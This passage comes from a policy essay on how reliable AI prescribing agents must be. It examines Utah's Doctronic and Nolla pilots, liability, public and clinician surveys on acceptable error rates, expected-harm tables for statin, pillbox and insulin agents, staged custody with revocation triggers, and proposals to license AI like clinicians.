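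These rules would make the agent much safer for the 74-year-old woman, since a kidney test could reveal that her apixaban was building up. But the memorandum doesn't mention ticagrelor, another drug on Doctronic's list that makes bleeding more likely. The office's later summary of contract changes also doesn't include the new apixaban rules, although Doctronic may have adopted them without a formal amendment.

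### Who answers for a mistake

Utah has waived some licensing rules but not patients' right to sue. Even so, Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Under the office's current FAQ, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance that covers their AI or self-insure.

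The FAQ also tells patients that a licensed doctor remains responsible and that the doctor's licensing standards are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's contract, in which the state agrees not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI and is involved in a renewal only as the named prescriber. An injured patient could still sue, but the licensing division has promised not to discipline the doctor for that role.

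It is also unclear who would lose such a lawsuit. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed licensing AI systems the way states license clinicians. Companies would then have to meet a common standard before deployment, and Utah wouldn't have to negotiate new benchmarks for each one.

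Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. A later administration could decide to do so.

### The pilots of October 2026

Utah expanded the programme in October despite the criticism. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports three new pilots that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review: Nolla's acne app, a renewal service from August AI, and a physical therapy programme for women from Expect Fitness. The last two had not begun when ASCO AI in Oncology published its report on October 8. Bruce reports that the large health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also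 signed on to the state's experiment.

Nolla's agent goes further than Doctronic's because it can start a treatment. It examines photographs of an adult's face, asks set questions and chooses from treatments the company approved in advance. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. These limits matter more than Nolla's report that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations, since a language model that can only choose from a short list of creams has few ways to cause serious harm.

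Nolla's agent can act alone after 100 patients. Even if none of them had a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still be about 3%. That test may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using if it irritates her skin, but it would be reckless for a blood thinner such as apixaban. The office's principle is to demand more evidence when a mistake does more harm or is harder to undo, yet Doctronic needs the same 250 prescriptions for blood thinners as for any other group of drugs.

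Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA permission before the pilot began. The Utah office says that its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority, but that leaves her question open.

Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. According to the FAQ, they will examine the clinical and technical sides of new proposals before approval. This should help prevent another contract without a numeric benchmark. It won't show how an approved agent performs on patients, so the independent review of Doctronic's results is more important.

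Doctronic's initial 12 months ended in October. In late November, the office's FAQ still gave October 2026 as the end of the pilot and described any extension as the office's decision.

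## How reliable is reliable enough?

Requiring 99% reliability would be dangerously lax for an agent that adjusts insulin, but may be stricter than necessary for one that renews atorvastatin prescriptions. The right requirement depends on how badly an error could hurt the patient, whether anyone is likely to catch it in time, and what would happen to the patient without the agent. Much of the disagreement about medical AI arises because people compare the agent with different alternatives.

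### What does the agent have to beat?

The simplest standard is that an agent should do the job as reliably as the average person who does it now. An agent that meets this standard leaves patients no worse off on average, and researchers can measure how often people make mistakes. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar standard in April 2026. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, their plan would require a clinical AI to score at least as well as the median human test-taker on the US medical licensing exams. But the average includes people who are tired, careless or badly trained, so a patient with a good caregiver could be worse off with the agent.

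British law on self-driving cars sets a higher bar. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, says these vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which rules out comparison with drunk or reckless ones. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for US state legislators from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), similarly uses a "reasonably prudent" clinician as its benchmark. Neither phrase includes a number, so a regulator would still have to find out how often careful people make mistakes.

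Where the best tools are available, a stricter standard compares the agent with a careful person who uses them, such as a nurse with a barcode scanner or a doctor with an AI adviser. But many patients will never have access to those tools, and this standard could deny them an agent that would help.

Emanuel expects AI to pass even this test. In an August 2026 paper, he, the investor Vinod Khosla and others predicted that AI alone will outperform doctors who use AI (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). They reason that doctors will sometimes overrule an AI that is right. Suppose an agent is right 99.9% of the time and a doctor catches a third of its errors. If she also wrongly overrules one in 1,000 of its correct decisions, the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. If she wrongly overrules only one in 10,000, it falls to about 0.08%. For renewals, wrongly overruling the agent may only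 mean a phone call to the patient, which is much less harmful than a wrongful approval.

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the prediction "remains unproven" because the studies behind it weren't based on real-world medicine. Some of the authors also have a financial interest in AI. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son, a co-author, runs a virtual clinic.

Others want an AI to be at least as good as the best people. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists about AI that supports their diagnoses. Twenty-two per cent said it should make fewer errors than the best dermatologist, and another 30% said it should match the best. A wide safety margin protects patients if a trial has underestimated the agent's errors, but waiting for it can also lead to deaths. Suppose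 people make 100 serious errors a year among 100,000 patients, and an agent would make 50. Waiting until it would make only 20 means 50 extra serious errors for each year of the wait.

Zero tolerance works better as a design rule for a short list of catastrophic errors that ordinary software can block, such as ordering methotrexate daily, than as a standard for all of an agent's work. No trial can prove that an agent's error rate is zero. An agent could get close by escalating every difficult case, but that would leave patients waiting for a doctor. Some people would still tolerate no errors. In interviews for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI, and most expected healthcare technology not to make mistakes.

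The most generous standard is net benefit, which counts everyone the agent would affect, including people who now get no help. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, defended the Doctronic pilot partly on these grounds in Nolan (2026), *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*. Bergman argues that AI that only assists doctors can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. ALEC's draft would let people who can't see a clinician in reasonable time use an agent even if it had reached its patient limit. However, they would need a doctor's referral or attestation, which may be hard to get for people who can't see a doctor.

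The main objection to net benefit is that the total can improve while some patients are worse off. British law guards against this by requiring self-driving vehicles both to match careful drivers and to make the roads safer overall. A similar combination would suit medicines. An agent should leave each group of patients no worse off than the best alternative they can realistically get, and software should block a few catastrophic errors. By that standard, the same renewal agent could be good enough for a patient without a doctor but not for a patient who has one.

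### What do people say they would accept?

People tend to say they would accept fewer errors from a machine than from a person. For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues polled staff at a Copenhagen radiology department about reading knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. On average, 44 staff would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people but 6.8% from AI. In earlier research, people made errors in 10% to 14% of such cases, and the AI that the department had just introduced was wrong in 13%. The AI was therefore about as accurate as people, but its error rate was nearly twice what the staff would accept from AI.

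The poll was small and informal, and its respondents included secretaries. Everyone answered the question about people first. The researchers left out one person who would have accepted errors from AI in 80% of cases. Including that answer would raise the average limit for AI to about 8.4%, still below the limit for people.

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction but accept even fewer errors* reports a survey of 3,086 people in Germany that found low tolerance for errors outside medicine too. As the title suggests, people thought these algorithms were more accurate than they are and wanted them to be even more accurate than that.

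People seem to care less about who makes the decision when they have to choose between whole arrangements. For *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) asked 181 people recruited through a British eye charity to rank 13 ways of deciding whether a patient needs more treatment. The options differed in error rate, speed, and whether a person or an AI read and checked the scan. Whether a person or an AI read the scan first made almost no difference. Adding a human check raised an option's score by about 2.6 points and adding an AI check raised it by 2.4, while cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% raised it by 1.8.

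These patients may have overestimated how much a second check helps. They may also be unusual, since more than half of the people who started the survey didn't finish the ranking. Still, their answers suggest that some of what looks like dislike of AI is a wish for accuracy and a second check.

The reliability people accept also depends on who would otherwise do the job. In a study by Partridge and colleagues, about 52% of dermatologists wanted an AI that supports their own diagnoses to match or beat the best dermatologist. 38% wanted the same of an AI that non-specialist healthcare workers use to screen for melanoma.

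American prescribers are much more sceptical about giving an agent custody. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 of them, mostly from one university-associated hospital system. For low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported letting an AI renew prescriptions without a clinician's approval if the patient had no complex conditions, and 14% if the patient did. At most 5% supported autonomous renewals of high-risk drugs or any autonomous new prescriptions. The researchers think people with negative views may have been more likely to respond.

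The public is also wary. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis or treatment, and 30% were comfortable. For prescription refills, 86% of people with high incomes were open to AI, with or without human review, compared with 59% of those with low incomes. This gap is a problem for the net-benefit argument, because people with low incomes often have the most trouble getting care.

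People's tolerance for false alarms can fall once they use a system. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of AI that prioritises chest X-rays in the NHS, radiologists and radiographers expected to accept some false alarms because they preferred them to missed cancers. After using the software, few found the number of false alarms acceptable. Doctors who say they want a cautious prescribing agent may likewise change their minds after a month of needless escalations.

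### Is a stricter standard for machines unfair?

Scale alone is not a good reason to demand fewer errors from an AI agent than from doctors. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale, but this is equally true of doctors. If 1% of a million renewals are wrong, 10,000 patients get the wrong prescription whether one agent or 1,000 doctors issued them.

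Common-cause failure, in which one fault affects many patients at once, is a better reason for concern. In 2016, TPP, a British software company, found that its record system had been miscalculating some patients' QRISK2 scores, which doctors use to estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke when deciding whether to prescribe a statin. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the errors affected about 100 patients at each of 2,600 practices, some possibly as far back as 2009. Most of the errors were too small to change anyone's treatment, and the British medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to be low, but a bigger error could have put thousands of people on the wrong treatment.

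The same case shows an advantage of software. Once TPP understood the fault, it could correct the calculator everywhere and help practices find the patients who needed a new score. If doctors at 2,600 practices had each made their own arithmetic mistakes, nobody could have found them all.

Requiring a lower average error rate does little to protect against faults that affect many patients at once. Suppose one agent makes 100 scattered errors in a million prescription renewals a year. Another makes none in most years, but each year has a one in 1,000 chance of a fault that causes errors in 100,000 renewals. Both average 100 errors a year, yet the second would almost certainly look perfect in a trial. Limiting how many patients depend on one version and releasing updates gradually would be safer.

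Liability is also a legitimate worry. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. LaRocco and colleagues gave prescribers four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. In every case, the prescribers held the developer, regulator and health system more responsible on average than the patient and her doctor. They blamed the patient least, even though she had agreed to the AI's involvement.

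Even if errors are rare, people injured by them need a way to get compensation. Insurance would help, but an insurer has to plan for many claims at once. ALEC's draft gives the example of a policy paying up to $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. If one fault injured 1,000 patients, $3 million would come to $3,000 each. Under the draft, though, cover should reflect the number of patients, so a large company would presumably need far more.

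Uncertainty justifies a safety margin too, but only a temporary one. Doctors have been renewing prescriptions for decades, while an agent may have only a few months of results. A regulator can allow for this by comparing the upper end of the agent's confidence interval with the human rate. A larger trial then needs a smaller margin, as with glucose sensors. A permanent rule that machines must be five times safer, however much evidence there is, would be harder to defend, because it would leave some patients with a more dangerous human alternative.

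### Calculating the expected harm

A threshold should reflect the harm that an agent's errors are likely to do. For each kind of error, multiply how often it happens by its severity and by the chance that nobody catches it in time, then add up the results:

expected harm = Σ (rate × severity × chance that nobody catches it in time).

Comparing routines requires the number of errors per patient-year, which is the error rate per decision times the number of decisions a year. Severity here means the chance that an uncaught error leads to lasting injury, hospital admission or death. A more detailed measure would count a death more heavily than a short hospital stay.

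The table applies this method to three agents. One renews atorvastatin, a statin, four times a year. Another controls a machine that fills a weekly pillbox for someone on ten drugs, including apixaban and methotrexate. The third sets a daily dose of long-acting insulin. All the rates and probabilities are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for agents like these.

| Error | Assumed error rate | Assumed chance of serious injury if uncaught | Assumed chance nobody catches it in time | Serious injuries per 10,000 patient-years |
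|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statin renewal (4 a year)** | | | | **0.2** |
| Renews despite a dangerous new interaction | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Lets the prescription lapse | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | Less than 0.01 |
| **Pillbox (52 a year)** | | | | **2** |
| Leaves out or misplaces a low-risk tablet | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Doubles or leaves out a week's apixaban | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.3 |
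| Puts weekly methotrexate in every day's compartment | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 50% | 1.3 |
| **Insulin dose (365 a year)** | | | | **47** |
| Sets a slightly wrong dose | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 9 |
| Sets a dose far too low, or none | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 1 |
| Sets a dose far too high | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 50% | 37 |

With these assumptions, the pillbox agent puts low-risk tablets in the wrong place 1,000 times as often as it makes the methotrexate error, but the methotrexate error does three times as much harm in total. Making the low-risk errors ten times rarer would greatly improve the agent's accuracy but reduce total harm by only a fifth, while keeping methotrexate out of the machine would reduce total harm by two-thirds.

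Suppose a regulator allows an agent's errors to cause at most one serious injury per 10,000 patient-years. For comparison, older people have about 25 drug-related emergency admissions per 10,000 patient-years. The statin agent could make nearly five times as many errors as in the table and still pass. The pillbox agent would pass if it no longer handled methotrexate. The insulin agent would have to cut its expected harm by 98%. Even if it made no other errors, it could set a dangerously high dose at most once in 365,000 doses. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit would take about 1.1 million doses, or 3,000 patient-years, without such an error.

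That limit may be too strict for insulin because diabetes is dangerous to manage by any method. In the registry study by Karges and colleagues, young people with type 1 diabetes who adjusted their own pumps had 663 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 10,000 patient-years. An agent that prevented 200 of those episodes and caused 47 new ones would fail the test, even though its users would have 153 fewer episodes overall. A better test for insulin would compare all serious injuries with and without the agent.

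The same comparison can justify a weak agent for someone who has no alternative. Suppose one in 200 people like the 74-year-old woman would have a heart attack or stroke if they went without atorvastatin for a year, which is 50 serious injuries per 10,000 patient-years. Even an agent that did 100 times as much harm as the one in the table would be better than no agent for people who would otherwise go without the drug.

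The agent's total depends on guesses about how common each error is. If very high insulin doses were ten times as common as the table assumes, the total would rise from 47 to 375. Doubling the number of slightly wrong doses would raise it only to 56. Developers should therefore put most of their testing into finding rare, severe errors, because a wrong guess about those could change the decision.

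### How long is there to notice?

An insulin overdose can injure someone within hours, while a lapsed statin prescription may do no harm for months. The longer an error takes to cause harm, the more likely someone is to catch it first. If someone notices with probability *c* each day, the chance that nobody notices in *t* days is (1 − *c*)^*t*.

| Time before the error does lasting harm | Nobody notices, if the daily chance of noticing is 10% | Nobody notices, if it is 1% |
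|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 99% |
| 7 days | 48% | 93% |
| 30 days | 4% | 74% |
| 90 days | Less than 0.01% | 40% |

When errors are fairly easy to notice, an agent whose errors take a month to do harm can make about 21 times as many as one whose errors take a day, and cause the same total harm. When errors are hard to notice, the extra time makes little difference. Apixaban building up in the woman's blood is hard to notice, so regular blood tests would make renewals safer than a small improvement in the agent would.

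An error counts as caught only if someone can still undo its effects. Sugar can reverse an insulin overdose if someone acts soon enough, and a patient who has run out of a statin can restart it when she notices. But a doubled dose of apixaban can cause a brain bleed, and the damage may be permanent by the time anyone connects the two. Errors with irreversible effects therefore need a much lower limit on how often they occur, or a check before the patient takes the tablet.

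Giving an agent custody removes one of the people who might notice its errors. If a doctor has been catching 80% of them, removing her makes uncaught errors five times as common, so the agent would have to make 80% fewer errors to keep patients equally safe. If she catches only a third, it would have to make a third fewer. A clinic can't work out how much safety it would lose unless it has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch. Amoei and colleagues point out that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it is working.

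### One pass mark or custody in stages?

With a single pass mark, every company knows what it has to achieve, and the requirement is harder to negotiate away. But if regulators set the mark high enough for apixaban, they need tens of thousands of cases before the agent can renew anything. Passing once also doesn't show that the agent is still safe after an update.

Handing over control in stages limits the harm from mistakes while evidence builds up. ALEC's draft would give a new clinical AI a provisional licence, normally for at least two years. The regulator could limit its patients, locations and functions, and could require doctors to review a set number of cases first. The regulator could later suspend the licence if the AI's results got worse.

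Stages have their own weakness, which is that success at one stage may not predict success at the next. While a doctor approves every order, patients stay safe partly because of her. A company that has spent a year reaching the final stage will also resist going back. The regulator and the company should therefore agree in writing, before the agent starts, what will cost it custody. For prescription renewals, the conditions might look like this:

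| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent makes an error on the zero-tolerance list, such as ordering methotrexate daily | It stops handling that drug for every patient the same day |
| Doctors find six or more errors in 400 randomly chosen renewals | A doctor approves every renewal in that drug group again |
| The developer changes the model or its instructions | A doctor approves renewals until the new version passes its tests |
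| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors planted in their queue | The agent gets no further custody until the clinic fixes the reviews |
| A hospital or pharmacy sends faulty records | The agent escalates every case that depends on them |

The numbers are illustrative, but a clinic can check whether they are sensible. If an agent makes errors in 0.5% of renewals, doctors would find about two in a sample of 400 and would have only a 2% chance of finding six or more. If its error rate rises to 2%, that chance rises to about 81%. A stricter trigger would catch more bad agents but also take custody away from more good ones. These figures assume that the doctors notice every error in the sample, which they probably won't.

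Taking custody back from an agent requires someone who is ready to do its work. Suppose an agent serves 5,000 patients, each with five prescriptions that need renewing four times a year. If it loses custody, doctors have about 385 extra renewals every working day, which would take more than six hours at a minute each. ALEC's draft would require a company that loses its licence to transfer patient data within 72 hours. If the woman had only two apixaban tablets left, she would run out before then.

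Even an agent with custody of a patient's medicines would have to pass some cases to a doctor. In LaRocco and colleagues' study, 67% of prescribers would not let an AI prescribe unless it automatically handed over any case where its confidence fell below a set level. No single body had majority support to set that level, but only 5% would leave it to AI companies. When several treatments were reasonable, 71% wanted to see the options compared. When the AI had little experience of similar patients, 47% wanted it to make no recommendation, and 37% still wanted to see the options.

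LaRocco and colleagues conclude that an agent with enough safeguards resembles a closely supervised tool more than an independent prescriber. That may be true for complicated patients, but an agent that renewed four out of five statin prescriptions alone and escalated the fifth would still be in charge of most of the work.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Doctors also gain independence in stages, and can lose it. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) use this as a model for regulating generative AI. They argue that the FDA's device rules suit software with one narrow task, while a language model can interpret test results, choose doses and advise patients.

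Under a proposal that Penn LDI summarises, an AI would first take exams in the tasks it is meant to do. It would then work under supervision at selected health systems, much like a doctor in residency. Its licence would specify which tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could set tighter limits or switch the AI off. The AI would take updated tests every year, and a licensing board could demand changes, put the AI on probation or revoke its licence. The board would also publish a list of disciplined models.

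Under the proposal, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable while an AI works under close supervision or does high-risk tasks. Liability would shift to the developer as the AI gained independence in lower-risk tasks. This would address many of the prescribers' complaints and give developers a reason not to ask for more independence than their agent can handle.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel support a similar system, run by a new federal office and paid for by developers. Bergman's example is an AI in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. Its first licence might let it take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Even these supporters of autonomous AI would start by giving it less control than Utah plans to give Doctronic.

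Bressman argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that passing a medical board exam is no longer a meaningful test of an AI. A model can answer the questions and still invent facts, give in to a patient's wishes or behave unpredictably with real patients. Passing is better evidence of a doctor's ability, because the doctor has usually also spent years treating people under supervision. For an agent, results from supervised work should count for much more than exam scores.

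Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" but raise other problems. They argue that someone would still have to test each model for its particular dangers before patients use it, so some central regulation would probably remain. They also consider liability unresolved and doubt that licensing boards could develop enough expertise in AI.

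The comparison with doctors also fails when a developer replaces the model, because an annual test could come 11 months after a bad update. Suspending a widely used model could interrupt care across the country, rather than just for the patients of one practice. A licence would therefore have to cover a specific version and include a plan for who takes over during a suspension.

Others think AI should not prescribe independently under any licence. Utah's medical board and Nilesh Desai, chief pharmacy officer at the University of Miami's medical school, think each renewal needs a professional's judgement. Desai calls refill authorisation "an important clinical checkpoint" in Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety* (2026). He would still let AI gather information and identify exceptions.

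Some licensing proposals are mainly meant to speed up adoption. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), another model bill for states, would declare that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human clinicians. ALEC's draft limits the regulator further, requiring a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients before a new rule could materially restrict what licensed AI may do. If the regulator took too long over an application, the company would automatically get a 90-day provisional licence once it swore that it met the minimum requirements.

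These provisions could stop doctors from blocking a useful competitor, but they make it hard to act early on rare dangers, since substantial evidence may emerge only after several patients have been hurt. ALEC's draft also requires companies to keep a copy of every version of their system for two years so investigators can reconstruct a decision. But the draft exempts outside language models that the company can't inspect, and such a model may be the part of the agent that made the mistake.
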